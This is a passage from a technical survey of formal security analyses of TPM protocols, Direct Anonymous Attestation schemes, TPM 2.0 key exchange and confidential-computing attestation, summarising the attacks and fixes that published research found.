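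Agreement and freshness are properties of single runs, whereas the anonymity that DAA is meant to provide requires that an adversary cannot distinguish between two systems.

### Registers that grow without bound

The Boot rule simplifies the TPM by overwriting the register, whereas a real TPM can only extend it:

```
Extend:    [ Reg(k, v), In(m) ] --[ ]-> [ Reg(k, h(<v, m>)) ]
```

After measurements *a* and *b*, the register contains h(⟨h(⟨zero, *a*⟩), *b*⟩), and a third measurement wraps this in another hash. The adversary can keep adding measurements indefinitely and can use an old register value as the next measurement. A tool that works backwards from a register value may never reach the initial value, because each value it finds may have come from an earlier one.

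Delaune, Kremer and colleagues (2011), in *Formal analysis of protocols based on TPM state registers*, found that neither ProVerif nor SPASS, a general theorem prover, finished when they modelled registers in the obvious way. Their clauses pair what the adversary can know with the register's value at the time. They extracted a set of special cases from these clauses, and ProVerif does finish on that set. They also proved that any query that follows from the full set of clauses follows from the special cases, so the extraction loses no attacks. They applied the method to a simplified version of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, and to a "digital envelope", which lets a user either open a secret or prove that they have given up the ability to open it.

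The envelope depends on nobody being able to undo an extension. *A Hybrid Analysis for Security Protocols with State* (2014) uses the theorem prover PVS to prove the facts about register history that the envelope needs, and combines them with a separate protocol tool. Its main lemma concerns a register's value at two times. If the later value's history includes measurement *m*, and the later value is not a continuation of the earlier one, then the machine must have restarted in between, and someone must have extended the register with *m* after the restart. The proof uses induction to cover histories of any length, so no tool has to enumerate them.

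*Automated verification of dynamic root of trust protocols* (2017) returns to ProVerif for a harder case, in which a running computer starts a measured program without rebooting. Its TPM model tests whether a register value is "small" and otherwise relies on the attacker's environment to supply new values, so ProVerif need not follow every long chain of register values. A comment in the code gives a fresh nonce as the "desired code", but the program computes the nonce from its context because this runs faster. Two requests in the same context then share a nonce, so the analysis may show replays that couldn't happen.

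### What studies of TPM authorization found

Authorization determines who may use a key inside a TPM. *Formal Analysis of Enhanced Authorization in the TPM 2.0* (Shao, Qin and colleagues, 2015) lists attacks that earlier researchers had found on TPM 1.2, including replayed authorization messages, impersonation among users who share a secret, and offline guessing of weak secrets. TPM 2.0 fixed the known flaws and introduced policies. For example, an administrator can let Alice sign with a key five times, and let Bob certify the same key only while a register has a given value.

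To satisfy a policy, the user opens a session and calls one command for each condition. The TPM accumulates these in a digest:

new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ type of condition ‖ parameter)

The TPM allows the key to be used if the final digest matches the value that the administrator stored with the key. As with registers, the chain has no maximum length. Shao and colleagues used Tamarin to prove two lemmas about a single link, then combined the links with a written induction. They concluded that nobody can use a key unless the same session has gone through every condition in the key's policy.

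Shao and colleagues also proved that a condition on a register still holds when the TPM uses the key. The TPM records the register's update counter when it checks the condition, and refuses to use the key if the counter has since changed. Tamarin could not complete this proof automatically, so they had to prove by induction that the counter only increases, and then make 352 choices by hand.

Conditions on the TPM's general-purpose counters lack this second check, and Shao and colleagues found an attack on a proposed electronic identity scheme that relied on such a condition. The scheme was supposed to allow three guesses at a PIN. A thief opens two sessions, and both pass the check that the counter is 0. The thief increments the counter once, both sessions pass the check that it is 1, and each session then allows a guess. Repeating this gives six guesses instead of three, and more sessions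 would presumably give more. Both of the mechanism's intended properties hold during the attack. Shao and colleagues found it because they wrote an extra lemma about what an administrator might wrongly expect.

Shao and colleagues found two more problems when they let the TPM run commands in parallel. In one, a command updates the digest before it stores the accompanying restrictions, so a simultaneous request could use the key without them. In the other, someone extends a register after the TPM has checked its value but before the TPM has recorded its update counter. They call these attacks theoretical and recommend that a TPM finish each command before it starts the next. Their model leaves out the attestation commands, so its results do not extend to quotes.

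### Checking one tool against another

If two tools with different methods prove the same property, a bug in either tool is less likely to explain the result. Morio and colleagues compared Tamarin and ProVerif on 121 Tamarin models containing 566 lemmas, 523 of which ProVerif accepted after translation. In models without XOR, an operation ProVerif handles poorly, both tools gave a definite answer on 238 lemmas and agreed on 237. They disagreed on one lemma, from a model that had lost four of its timing restrictions in translation.

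The comparison also led Morio and colleagues to report a bug in ProVerif that could produce wrong results, and they found a related bug while working with its developers. The developers fixed both in a development version, and six earlier verdicts became inconclusive.

However, ProVerif often gave no answer. Tamarin proved 299 of the properties that must hold in every run, and ProVerif confirmed 179 of them. For most of the other 120, ProVerif was inconclusive or reached the time or memory limit. The sample also excludes models written for SAPIC, the front end that Shao and colleagues used for their TPM study, so the agreement rate may not apply to TPM models.

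Agreement between tools is not evidence that the model matches the protocol, because the translation copies any mistake in the model. Suppose the Quote rule signs ⟨*n*, *v*⟩ but the modeller writes ⟨*v*, *n*⟩ in the signature check of the Accept rule. The appraiser then never accepts an honest quote. If it accepts nothing at all, both lemmas hold trivially, and both tools report success. Modellers guard against this with a lemma stating that at least one run reaches acceptance.

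Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, surveyed 16 users of these tools, most of them experts. On average, participants rated their confidence that their models matched the real protocol at about 3.6 out of 5. Half blamed the lack of a systematic way to check, and half blamed the difficulty of modelling state or other complex behaviour. Seven said the tools silently ignored some semantic errors in a model.

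TPMs came up in the survey as a particular difficulty for ProVerif. Seven of its 13 users rated its support for state as insufficient or in need of significant improvement, and one had departed substantially from a protocol's specification to make the tool finish. A proof obtained this way may not apply to the real protocol. Among the 12 Tamarin users, ten had examined counterexamples by hand to confirm that they were not real attacks, and eight had corrected the model as a result. Although Tamarin's search is exact, a genuine run of a faulty model may be impossible in the real protocol. The sample is small and self-selected, so these figures are only a rough guide.

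### Outside the symbolic model

A symbolic proof covers only attacks that the model's equations can express. For example, anyone who has both *x* ⊕ *y* and *y* can recover *x*, but the translation into ProVerif does not fully capture this property of XOR. In 19 cases ProVerif proved a property that Tamarin had refuted with an attack. A proof can also miss attacks that exploit a weakness in a real hash or signature algorithm if the modeller has not written that weakness into the equations. *Automated Proof for Authorization Protocols of TPM 2.0 in Computational Model* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2014) narrowed this gap for authorization with a machine-generated computational proof.

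The model also does not cover errors in code. The appraiser in the five rules compares nonces because the modeller wrote it that way, but a programmer may forget the comparison, and researchers have found reference code without a freshness check.

The time variables in a lemma order events but do not measure durations. An attacker who recovered *k* by timing the TPM's signatures could answer every future challenge, but the model does not capture this attack because its *k* never leaves the TPM. A modeller can add a rule that gives the adversary a key and records the event Leaked(*T*). Agreement and freshness then hold only for TPMs whose keys have not leaked, and one TPM's leak does not affect quotes from another. Determining whether a given chip leaks its key requires measurements on the chip.

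## Anonymous attestation: what symbolic and computational proofs found

An ordinary quote identifies the TPM that signed it, because all of that TPM's quotes verify under the same public key. A bank and a shop that both attest a customer's laptop could compare records and discover that they deal with the same machine. Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is meant to prevent this. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed the first scheme in 2004, after critics had called the TPM a threat to privacy. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, cite an estimate that over 500 million computers contained a TPM 1.2, which must support that scheme, and a claim that users had switched on only 5% of these TPMs.

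In DAA, an issuer admits genuine TPMs to a group, and any member can sign on the group's behalf. The appraiser checks every signature with the issuer's public key, so the key doesn't reveal which member signed. A car that signed all its messages with an ordinary key would leave a trail of its movements. *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild* (Casey, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents vehicles as a practical use for DAA.

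DAA splits the attester into a TPM and a host. The TPM is slow, so it does little more than hold the secret key and compute with it. The host, which is the rest of the computer, stores the credential, does most of the arithmetic and handles network communication. A compromised host should not be able to sign without its TPM.

### Joining, signing and revocation

The version described here is Mechanism 4 of ISO/IEC 20008-2:2013, which early versions of the TPM 2.0 specification implement. It uses a public point *P* on an elliptic curve, and [*x*]*P* means the sum of *x* copies of *P*. Computing [*x*]*P* is easy, but recovering *x* from the result, known as the discrete logarithm problem, should be infeasible.

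The manufacturer gives each TPM a key pair called the endorsement key, and the issuer knows the public half. The issuer's own private key is a pair of numbers, (*x*, *y*). A platform, meaning a TPM with its host, joins the group as follows:

1. The issuer encrypts a nonce *n* and a fresh MAC key *km* with the TPM's public endorsement key. The host passes the message to the TPM.
2. The TPM decrypts it, derives a secret *t* and computes *Q* = [*t*]*P*. It returns *Q*, a proof that it knows *t*, and a MAC of both under *km*.
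3. The issuer checks the MAC and the proof. It then picks a random *r* and computes a credential: *A* = [*r*]*P*, *B* = [*y*]*A* and *C* = [*x*]*A* + [*rxy*]*Q*. It encrypts the credential with the endorsement key and sends it back.
4. The TPM decrypts the credential, adds *D* = [*t*]*B* and gives all four points to the host.

The issuer has now certified *t* without seeing it. The proof in step 2 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The TPM picks a random *u* and computes

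*U* = [*u*]*P*, *v* = Hash(*P*, *Q*, *U*, issuer's public key, *n*), *w* = *u* + *v* · *t*

and sends *v* and *w*. The issuer calculates [*w*]*P* − [*v*]*Q*, which equals *U* if the TPM knows *t*, and checks that hashing the result with the other values gives *v*. Suppose *t* = 7, *u* = 5 and *v* = 3, so that *w* = 26. The issuer gets [26]*P* − [21]*P* = [5]*P*, which is *U*. (Real values have about 256 bits.) A cheat without *t* has to fix *U* before learning *v*, and then cannot find a *w* that fits.

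To sign, the host multiplies the four points of the credential by a fresh random number to get *A*′, *B*′, *C*′ and *D*′. The new points still verify under the issuer's public key, but nobody can match them with the originals. The host also chooses a point *J*. The TPM returns *K* = [*t*]*J* and a zero-knowledge proof that the same *t* turns *J* into *K* and *B*′ into *D*′. The hash in this proof covers the message, so the proof serves as a signature on it.

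The choice of *J* determines whether anyone can link two signatures. If the host picks *J* at random, *K* differs every time. If the host computes *J* by hashing a basename, a fixed string that names the appraiser, one platform always produces the same *K* for that appraiser. A shop could then recognise a returning platform without learning which one it is, but could not match its records with those of an appraiser that uses another basename.

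Anonymity makes it harder to exclude a TPM whose secret has leaked. If the secret becomes public, appraisers can add it to a list and reject any signature in which *K* = [*t*]*J* for a listed *t*. This does not help when a thief keeps the secret private. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, describes an alternative from EPID, Intel's version of DAA, in which the list contains the *J* and *K* of offending signatures. Each signer must then prove, for every pair on the list, that its own secret did not produce that *K*, so signing takes more work as the list grows.

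Smyth and colleagues list four properties that a DAA scheme should have. Signatures must be anonymous, only a TPM can make them, nobody but an honest TPM can make a signature that appears to come from it, and the signer decides whether signatures are linkable. Anonymity has to hold even if the issuer is dishonest, but linkability needs an honest issuer, because a dishonest one could give a cheating signer a new credential for every signature.

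### Early analyses in ProVerif

The equations that symbolic tools used for encryption and signatures did not cover zero-knowledge proofs. In *Zero-Knowledge in the Applied Pi-calculus and Automated Verification*, Backes, Maffei and Unruh (2007) introduced equations that describe what such a proof reveals and when a recipient accepts it. They also devised an automatic translation of these equations into rules that ProVerif can process. They used this method for the first mechanized analysis of DAA, which covered the original scheme, based on RSA rather than elliptic curves.

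In Backes and colleagues' model, an adversary could not tell two DAA signatures apart. However, if one TPM's endorsement key leaked, an adversary could join in that TPM's name. They fixed this weakness in the join by including the TPM's identity in the zero-knowledge proof.

Smyth and colleagues considered their privacy test too narrow, because each signer could obtain only one credential and could not sign until both signers had theirs. They wrote a more general definition, in which the adversary controls the issuer and has already seen signatures from two platforms. The definition requires that the adversary, given a new signature, cannot tell which of the two platforms made it. In ProVerif, the two cases form a single program with a marker wherever they differ, and the tool tries to show that no adversary can distinguish them.

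With this definition they found a privacy flaw in the RSA-based scheme. A platform computes a pseudonym from its secret and Hash(basename), both when it joins and when it signs. If one company issues credentials and also checks signatures, and uses the same basename for both, the platform's pseudonym is the same each time. The company knows which TPM joined because it used that TPM's endorsement key, so it can identify the TPM behind each signature. A passive eavesdropper can exploit the flaw too.

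Their fix has the platform compute Hash(0 ‖ basename) when it joins and Hash(1 ‖ basename) when it signs, so the pseudonyms differ even if the basenames match. They used ProVerif to prove that the revised scheme meets their definition.

An elliptic-curve scheme was harder to model. *Formal analysis of anonymity in ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2011) proved anonymity assuming that the adversary gains nothing by randomising a credential again. The model also omits the join, so the analysis could not have revealed an attack there.

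ProVerif's method of comparing two versions can also fail to prove privacy for protocols that do protect it, because it requires both versions to take the same branches. Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2017), in *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, replace the comparison with two easier-to-check conditions that together imply anonymity and unlinkability. The first is that relations between messages do not identify the sender. For example, a device that encrypts the challenge under its own key violates this condition if an attacker can send it the same challenge twice and compare the answers. The second is that an attacker who interferes with a session cannot make either party's checks succeed, since success or failure may reveal who is taking part. They extended the method to DAA and other protocols.

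### One leaked key in the elliptic-curve standard

*A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents the first mechanized analysis of Mechanism 4. Its Tamarin model covers every operation from setup to linking in 23 rules and more than 1,300 lines. The model allows any number of TPMs and hosts, which are separate parties joined by a channel that the adversary can neither read nor alter. The adversary controls the rest of the network and can obtain the secrets of any TPM or the issuer.

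The standard requires "a secure and authentic channel" between the TPM and the issuer but does not define one. Whitefield and colleagues therefore modelled the recommended way to build it, using the MAC and the encryption with the endorsement key from the join described above.

| Property of the join | No keys have leaked | Another TPM's endorsement key has leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The TPM has run the join at some time | Holds | Holds |
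| It ran the join with this issuer | Holds | Fails |
| Both sides agree on the data they exchanged | Holds | Fails |
| Each run by one side matches a separate run by the other | Fails | Fails |
| Only the issuer and the platform know the credential | Holds | Fails |

The last column describes honest platforms whose own keys are safe. These failures come from an attack in which the attacker has Alice's private endorsement key and Bob's TPM is honest.

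1. The issuer invites Alice's TPM to join. It encrypts *n* and *km* with Alice's public endorsement key.
2. The attacker intercepts the message and decrypts it. It encrypts the same *n* and *km* with Bob's public endorsement key and sends them to Bob.
3. Bob's TPM receives a well-formed request. It returns its own *Q*, with a valid proof and a valid MAC.
4. The issuer checks the proof and the MAC, and certifies Bob's *Q*. It encrypts the credential for Alice.
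5. The attacker decrypts the credential, keeps a copy, and encrypts it for Bob, whose platform accepts it.

The issuer now believes it has admitted Alice, but the credential is tied to Bob's secret. The attacker has also read a credential that only the issuer and Bob's platform should know.

The failure occurs because nothing links Bob's secret to his endorsement key. The MAC binds *Q* to *km*, and the issuer assumes that only Alice's TPM can obtain *km*, but this assumption fails if her endorsement key leaks. The zero-knowledge proof binds *Q* to the nonce and the issuer's public key, but its hash doesn't include an endorsement key. As a result, the issuer cannot verify that Bob's answer came from him.

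Whitefield and colleagues add the TPM's public endorsement key, *EK*, to that hash:

*v* = Hash(*EK*, *P*, *Q*, *U*, issuer's public key, *n*)

Bob's TPM now hashes Bob's key, while the issuer hashes Alice's, so the two values of *v* differ and the issuer aborts. Adding *EK* only to the MAC would not have worked, because the attacker knows *km* and could compute a new MAC with Alice's key in it. The attacker cannot compute a new proof for Bob's *Q* without Bob's secret.

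With the fix, the agreement property holds again. To certify Bob's *Q* in a session meant for Alice, the issuer would have to accept a proof for that *Q* with Alice's endorsement key in the hash. This cannot happen, because only Bob's TPM can make proofs for that *Q*, and it always puts Bob's key in the hash. Whitefield and colleagues changed the corresponding rules and equation, and verified the fix in Tamarin.

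The fix confines the damage to Alice's TPM, but an attacker who has her endorsement key can still generate a secret in software and join in her name. Signatures made with that secret are also anonymous, so appraisers have to rely on revocation.

The failure in the fourth row of the table can occur without a leaked key, because the issuer's last message contains nothing fresh and an attacker can replay an old credential to the same platform. Whitefield and colleagues also warn that anyone can send a platform messages to sign. Signing takes a lot of computation, so an attacker could use this to exhaust the device's resources.

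Signatures with fresh values of *J* proved unlinkable, and signatures from one platform with a fixed *J* proved linkable, as the design intends. To prove unlinkability, Whitefield and colleagues simplified the join and guided the proof by hand, because the full model had too many states to explore. Tamarin checked the other properties automatically, in three minutes for random basenames and ten for fixed ones.

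Backes and colleagues reported a similar attack on the RSA-based scheme six years before ISO published Mechanism 4. The omission may have remained because the standard leaves the channel's specification to other documents.

### A version for TPM 2.0 commands

On a real TPM, joining and signing each require the host to combine several smaller commands. An error in the order or parameters of these commands would not appear in a model that leaves them out. *Formal Analysis and Implementation of a TPM 2.0-based Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme* (Wesemeyer and colleagues, 2020) was the first symbolic analysis to include them explicitly.

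The scheme extends an earlier design by Chen and Li. A platform can use it to sign a message anonymously, to certify another key in its TPM, or to report the TPM's measurement registers. Only the register report gives evidence about the platform's software, since an ordinary DAA signature shows only that a genuine TPM took part. Wesemeyer and colleagues found that their scheme also needs the endorsement key in the join's proof. They published their models and an implementation in C++, which the European project FutureTPM used.

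### Definitions that prove too little or too much

Computational proofs of DAA had a separate history of errors, beginning with the definitions of security. Slides from IBM (2016) identify problems in three of them:

| Definition | Problem |
|---|---|
| Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) | It never outputs a signature, so it cannot describe how people use signatures in practice |
| Chen, Morrissey and Smart (2009) | It requires signatures to be random values, and no scheme can meet it |
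| Brickell, Chen and Li (2009) | A scheme with trivially forgeable signatures can meet it |

A correct proof under the last definition could still give no protection against forgery. Smyth and colleagues, who based their symbolic definition on it, point out that the criticism concerns its treatment of accountability, not privacy.

Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann replaced these definitions with one in the universal composability framework. Their definition compares the real scheme with an ideal system in which a trusted party records who has joined and who has signed what. The scheme is secure if no outside observer can tell the two systems apart, whatever other protocols are running at the same time. The definition treats the TPM and host as separate parties, so it can model cases where only one of them is corrupt.

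### Problems in the TPM 2.0 interface

Camenisch and colleagues then examined the commands that TPM 2.0 offers for DAA. In simplified form, a host needs three of them to obtain a signature:

- **Commit:** The host supplies a point *G*. The TPM picks a random *u* and returns *E* = [*u*]*G*.
- **Hash:** The host supplies the message and *E*. The TPM returns their hash, *c*, and marks it as safe to sign.
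- **Sign:** The TPM returns *s* = *u* + *c* · *t*.

Chen and Li published a proof that a host cannot obtain a signature on a message that the TPM has not approved. Xi and colleagues later showed that the proof was wrong. The proof simulates a TPM without knowing *t*, by choosing *c* and *s* first and calculating an *E* to match. This works only if *c* is the hash of the message that the host finally signs. But a host can request hashes of a thousand messages with the same *E* and then pick one, so the simulation succeeds only one time in a thousand. Camenisch and colleagues believe that no proof is possible for the interface as it stood, although the flaw in the proof is not an attack on the TPM.

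Xi and colleagues proposed that the TPM add a nonce when it signs. This makes a proof possible but creates a hidden channel. The nonce becomes part of the signature, so a maliciously designed TPM could put its encrypted serial number there. The host would see only a random-looking number, and anonymity would be lost. Camenisch and colleagues have the TPM commit to its nonce before the host chooses another. The signature then uses the XOR of the two, which is random if either nonce is.

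A more serious problem was that the host could choose any *G*. After one signature it knows *E*, *c* and *s*, and can calculate

[*s*]*G* − *E* = [*c* · *t*]*G*

Dividing by *c* gives [*t*]*G*. With *t* = 7, *u* = 5 and *c* = 3, the TPM returns *s* = 26, and the host computes [26]*G* − [5]*G* = [21]*G*, then divides by 3 to get [7]*G*. The TPM has applied its secret to a point the host chose, which makes it a static Diffie-Hellman oracle.

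The host can submit [*t*]*G* as the next *G* to obtain [*t*²]*G*, and continue in this way. A long sequence of such points makes *t* much easier to find. On one common type of 256-bit curve, the security level falls from the intended 128 bits to 85, so an attacker needs about nine trillion times less work. The remaining work may still be too much for most attackers.

The oracle also lets an attacker who takes over a host identify that machine's old signatures. Each signature contains a *J* and a *K* = [*t*]*J*. The attacker can submit the *J* from any signature collected in the past and compare the result with that signature's *K*. A match shows that the machine made the signature.

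In the revised interface, the TPM obtains *G* by hashing a string from the host, so the host can no longer feed back a point of its choice. But Mechanism 4 needs the TPM to work with *B*, which the issuer calculates from its private key, and nobody can find a string that hashes to a given point. Camenisch and colleagues therefore reversed the calculation to start from *B*, which the issuer and TPM get by hashing a nonce. The TPM returns *D* = [*t*]*B*, and the issuer computes *A* = [1/*y*]*B* and *C* = [*x*](*A* + *D*). Hash inputs start with 0 in the join and 1 in signatures, the same precaution that Smyth and colleagues had added to the RSA-based scheme.

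Camenisch and colleagues proved that a host which forges signatures through the new interface could also solve the discrete logarithm problem. They also strengthened anonymity by having the host add its own random secret to the TPM's. Signatures then remain anonymous even if the TPM is malicious, as long as the host is honest. Earlier schemes needed both to be honest. The proofs treat the hash function as a source of truly random values, a common simplification.

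### Which errors each method could find

A symbolic model could not have revealed the fall from 128 to 85 bits, because in such a model the adversary either knows a secret or does not. It also could not have revealed the mistake in Chen and Li's proof, because that mistake concerned the probability that a simulation succeeds.

A symbolic tool might have found the calculation of [*t*]*G*, but only if the model gave the adversary direct access to the TPM's commands and included enough elliptic-curve algebra. In the model by Whitefield and colleagues, the adversary cannot use the channel between host and TPM, and the equations cover only the calculations that the protocol itself performs, so Tamarin cannot find other ways of combining the same values. For instance, one equation states that [*w*]*P* − [*v*]*Q* gives *U* when *v* and *w* have the right form. One of the equations for checking signatures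 already needs 34 operators on its left-hand side.

Whether the hidden channel appears also depends on the model. It is absent from the Tamarin model, where the TPM always draws fresh nonces, but would appear if the adversary could choose a malicious TPM's nonces.

The computational work also had a gap. Camenisch and colleagues omit how the issuer authenticates a TPM during the join because, they say, all DAA protocols use the same standard procedure. Their proof assumes that the endorsement key authenticates the TPM's public key. Two years later, Whitefield and colleagues found their attack in the recommended ways of performing this authentication. The theorem therefore would not cover an implementation of the proven scheme with a faulty join.

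### Key exchange in TPM 2.0

A TPM 2.0 can also help two devices agree on a key for an encrypted connection. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis and Revision of the Two-Phase Key Exchange* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) examines the three protocols it supports, Full UM, Full MQV and SM2. In each, the TPM creates a temporary key pair, and the host sends the public half to the other device. The TPM then combines the long-term and temporary keys of both sides into a shared secret and gives it to the host, which hashes it to get the session key.

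Giving the host the secret before hashing exposes the secret to malware on the host. In Full UM, one of the secret's two parts is [*ab*]*P*, where *a* and *b* are Alice's and Bob's long-term private keys. This part is the same in every session, so malware that reads it once from the host's memory can impersonate Alice to Bob from then on, even though Alice's key never leaves her TPM. Zhang and Zhao recommend that the TPM do the hashing itself, or that the host protect the values and delete them immediately after use.

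Full MQV and SM2 are open to attacks in which Alice believes she shares a session key with Bob but shares it with Mallory. As in the DAA join, a device attaches a key to the wrong identity. In the known attacks, Mallory obtains the unhashed secret from Bob's side and uses it to work out Alice's session key. Mallory also has to either register a specially constructed long-term key or use a private key in calculations that the protocol does not include. A TPM creates its own keys at random and performs only its fixed commands, so it seems to prevent both.

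Zhang and Zhao tested this idea with a computational proof. In most models of key exchange, an adversary who corrupts a device learns its long-term key, but in theirs the adversary can only send commands to the TPM that holds the key. They also analysed the three protocols together, because one party might run MQV while the other answers with an SM2 key.

MQV and SM2 use part of a point's coordinate where a hash would be safer, and the proof assumes these bits are random. Zhang and Zhao tested this by generating 16,384 points on each of 17 curves. They found that the bits had only about one bit less randomness than the output of a standard hash function, which makes the assumption plausible for those curves but doesn't prove it.

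They concluded that the key exchange is secure if the unhashed secrets stay hidden, every device on the network uses a TPM, and nobody compromises a TPM. They call the last two conditions impractical, since many devices have no TPM and attackers can extract keys from some TPMs. They proposed a revision that needs neither condition and proved it secure. The revision also prevents an attacker who steals Alice's long-term key from using it to impersonate other people to her.

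### Standards and quantum computers

By the time Camenisch and colleagues published their DAA fixes, the Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of the changes for the next revision of TPM 2.0 and was reviewing the rest. The researchers were also discussing their schemes with ISO, Intel and the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for online authentication.

Whitefield and colleagues describe two changes in ISO/IEC 11889:2015, the international standard for TPM 2.0. The TPM derives *J* from a string it receives, and the issuer calculates *D* and proves it correct. Both changes are meant to prevent the TPM from acting as a Diffie-Hellman oracle, and neither puts the endorsement key in the join's proof. The changes also make current TPMs incompatible with Mechanism 4 as Whitefield and colleagues verified it, so the theorems about it do not automatically apply to those TPMs. Wesemeyer and colleagues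 still had to add the endorsement key in 2020, so anyone building a DAA system should check that the join's proof includes it.

A large quantum computer could break all of these schemes, since it could solve the discrete logarithm problem and break RSA. The main danger for ordinary quotes is that someone could forge new ones, but old elliptic-curve DAA signatures would also lose their anonymity. Each signature contains *J* and *K* = [*t*]*J*, so an attacker could recover *t* from stored signatures and see which came from the same TPM. An issuer that had kept each TPM's *Q* could also identify the signer.

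Cryptographers have proposed DAA schemes based on lattice problems, which they expect to resist quantum computers. These schemes need new computational proofs because the existing ones depend on discrete logarithms. Switching to lattices would not by itself fix the join protocol. If a lattice-based proof of knowledge left out the TPM's endorsement key, an attacker with one leaked key could still pass Bob's answer off as Alice's.

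## Symbolic analysis of confidential computing and attested TLS

The attack on the DAA join succeeds because nothing ties Bob's secret to his endorsement key. Similarly, a cloud customer can receive authentic evidence about an approved program and still send data to someone else, unless the evidence is tied to the encrypted connection that carries the data.

In confidential computing, a customer runs a program on a rented server, and the processor prevents the server's owner from reading or altering it. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a process, called an enclave. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine.

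### How a cloud processor attests a program

Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, give a simplified version of the attestation protocol for SGX servers in data centers:

1. When the owner sets up the server, Intel certifies the public key of its quoting enclave, a trusted program that signs reports. The certificate includes an identifier for the machine.
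2. The enclave to be attested asks the processor for a local report, and may add data of its own choice.
3. The quoting enclave checks the local report and signs a quote.
4. The appraiser checks Intel's signature on the certificate, the quoting enclave's signature on the quote, and the measurement.

The quote has the form

(*msr*, *plat*, *data*, Sign(*k*, ⟨*msr*, *plat*, *data*⟩))

where *msr* is the measurement of the enclave, *plat* describes the machine, *data* is what the enclave added, and *k* is the quoting enclave's private key.

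On an AMD server, firmware on a separate security processor signs the report. It can use a key derived from the chip's secrets and the firmware's version numbers, so an appraiser can reject reports from outdated firmware. Arm's CCA produces two linked pieces of evidence, one about the platform and one about the realm (the protected virtual machine).

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an approved program in the cloud. A quote shows that the program is running on a genuine machine somewhere, but not that the hospital's connection ends there. The program can link the quote to the connection by putting a value from the connection into *data*, which the signature covers. The processor does not interpret this value, so what the hospital can conclude depends on which value the protocol's designers chose.

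### Models of the processors' protocols

Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer published a formal model of SGX data center attestation in 2020. Antonino and colleagues later modelled a simplified version in Tamarin. In their model, the attacker controls the network and all untrusted software on the server, and can extract keys from any machine except those in the session under study. Tamarin proved that quotes are authentic for any number of sessions, assuming that the attested enclave and the quoting enclave behave as programmed.

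For TDX, the choice of trusted components turned out to matter. A trusted computing base is the set of components that have to work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and Intel states one for TDX. Sardar, in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, reports that integrity, freshness and secrecy all fail for Intel's stated base once the model includes the initialization phase. Earlier models began with the attestation protocol itself and could not have revealed this. Sardar (2024) summarizes the results for TDX and for Arm's CCA:

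| Model | Integrity | Freshness | Confidentiality | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, Intel's stated trusted base | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, trusted base proposed by the researchers | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, platform evidence | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, realm evidence | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The first row means that Intel's list of trusted components is not enough to support the guarantees, not that anyone has broken into a TDX server. For Arm, an appraiser could mistake old platform evidence for new. The Coq proof about isolation in Arm's firmware does not cover this flaw. Authentication fails in every row because attestation alone does not establish which server has answered.

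According to *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, the ProVerif model behind the Arm results assumes that the appraiser already has the platform's correct public key. It also assumes that a secure channel inside the chip delivers the realm's attestation key to the firmware that uses it.

Incomplete or changing documentation makes such models harder to build and check. According to the project's notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, Intel replaces old TDX specifications with new ones at the same web addresses, and the old versions disappear. A reader may therefore be unable to compare a model with the version it describes.

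In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) wrote their own security properties for the interface because AMD's specification defines none. Their Tamarin model covers launching a virtual machine, attesting it, deriving keys, swapping memory to disk and moving a running machine to another server. They analysed nearly a hundred properties and proved most of the critical ones.

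A virtual machine exchanges encrypted messages with the firmware, for example to request a report. Because these messages are not specific to one platform, several authentication and attestation properties fail, including part of the integrity of the attestation report.

A related problem is that AMD specifies little of the behavior of the migration agent, a protected virtual machine that supervises moves between servers. Paradžik and colleagues show that a cloud provider could comply with the specification and still mislead a customer into believing that a virtual machine is on a server with up-to-date firmware. These weaknesses are hard to fix because the same flexibility lets a virtual machine move without interruption. The researchers could not test the attacks on hardware because open-source tools did not yet fully support migration. Their model leaves out memory encryption, so its proofs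 do not cover attacks on it.

Cloud servers contain other devices that may need to attest themselves. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry protocol for this, and Cremers, Dax and Naska note in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* that it takes requirements and design ideas from TLS 1.3. A later Tamarin model was the first to cover all modes of SPDM 1.2 together. It showed that a network attacker could completely break authentication in the pre-shared key mode. The attack crosses from one mode to another, so separate models of each mode would have missed it. It also worked on the reference implementation, and the vulnerability received a severity score of 9 out of 10.

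### Evidence before, during and after the handshake

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake. In TLS 1.3, the client sends a temporary public value *X* = *g*^*x*, and the server replies with *Y* = *g*^*y*. Both sides can compute the shared secret *g*^*xy*, but an eavesdropper who sees only *X* and *Y* cannot. The server also sends a certificate, which links its name to a long-term public key, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The two sides derive keys for the rest of the handshake and for the application's data.

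Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software to this exchange. Designs differ in when the client receives that evidence or when the server produces it:

| Timing | How it works | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server puts existing evidence in its certificate, as in Intel's RA-TLS | Fits into standard TLS | The evidence is not fresh for each connection |
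| During the handshake | The server produces evidence in reply to the client's nonce | Fresh evidence without another round trip | The final application keys do not exist yet |
| After the handshake | The two sides exchange evidence over the established connection | Evidence can cover the finished session, and the client can ask again later | Extra delay |

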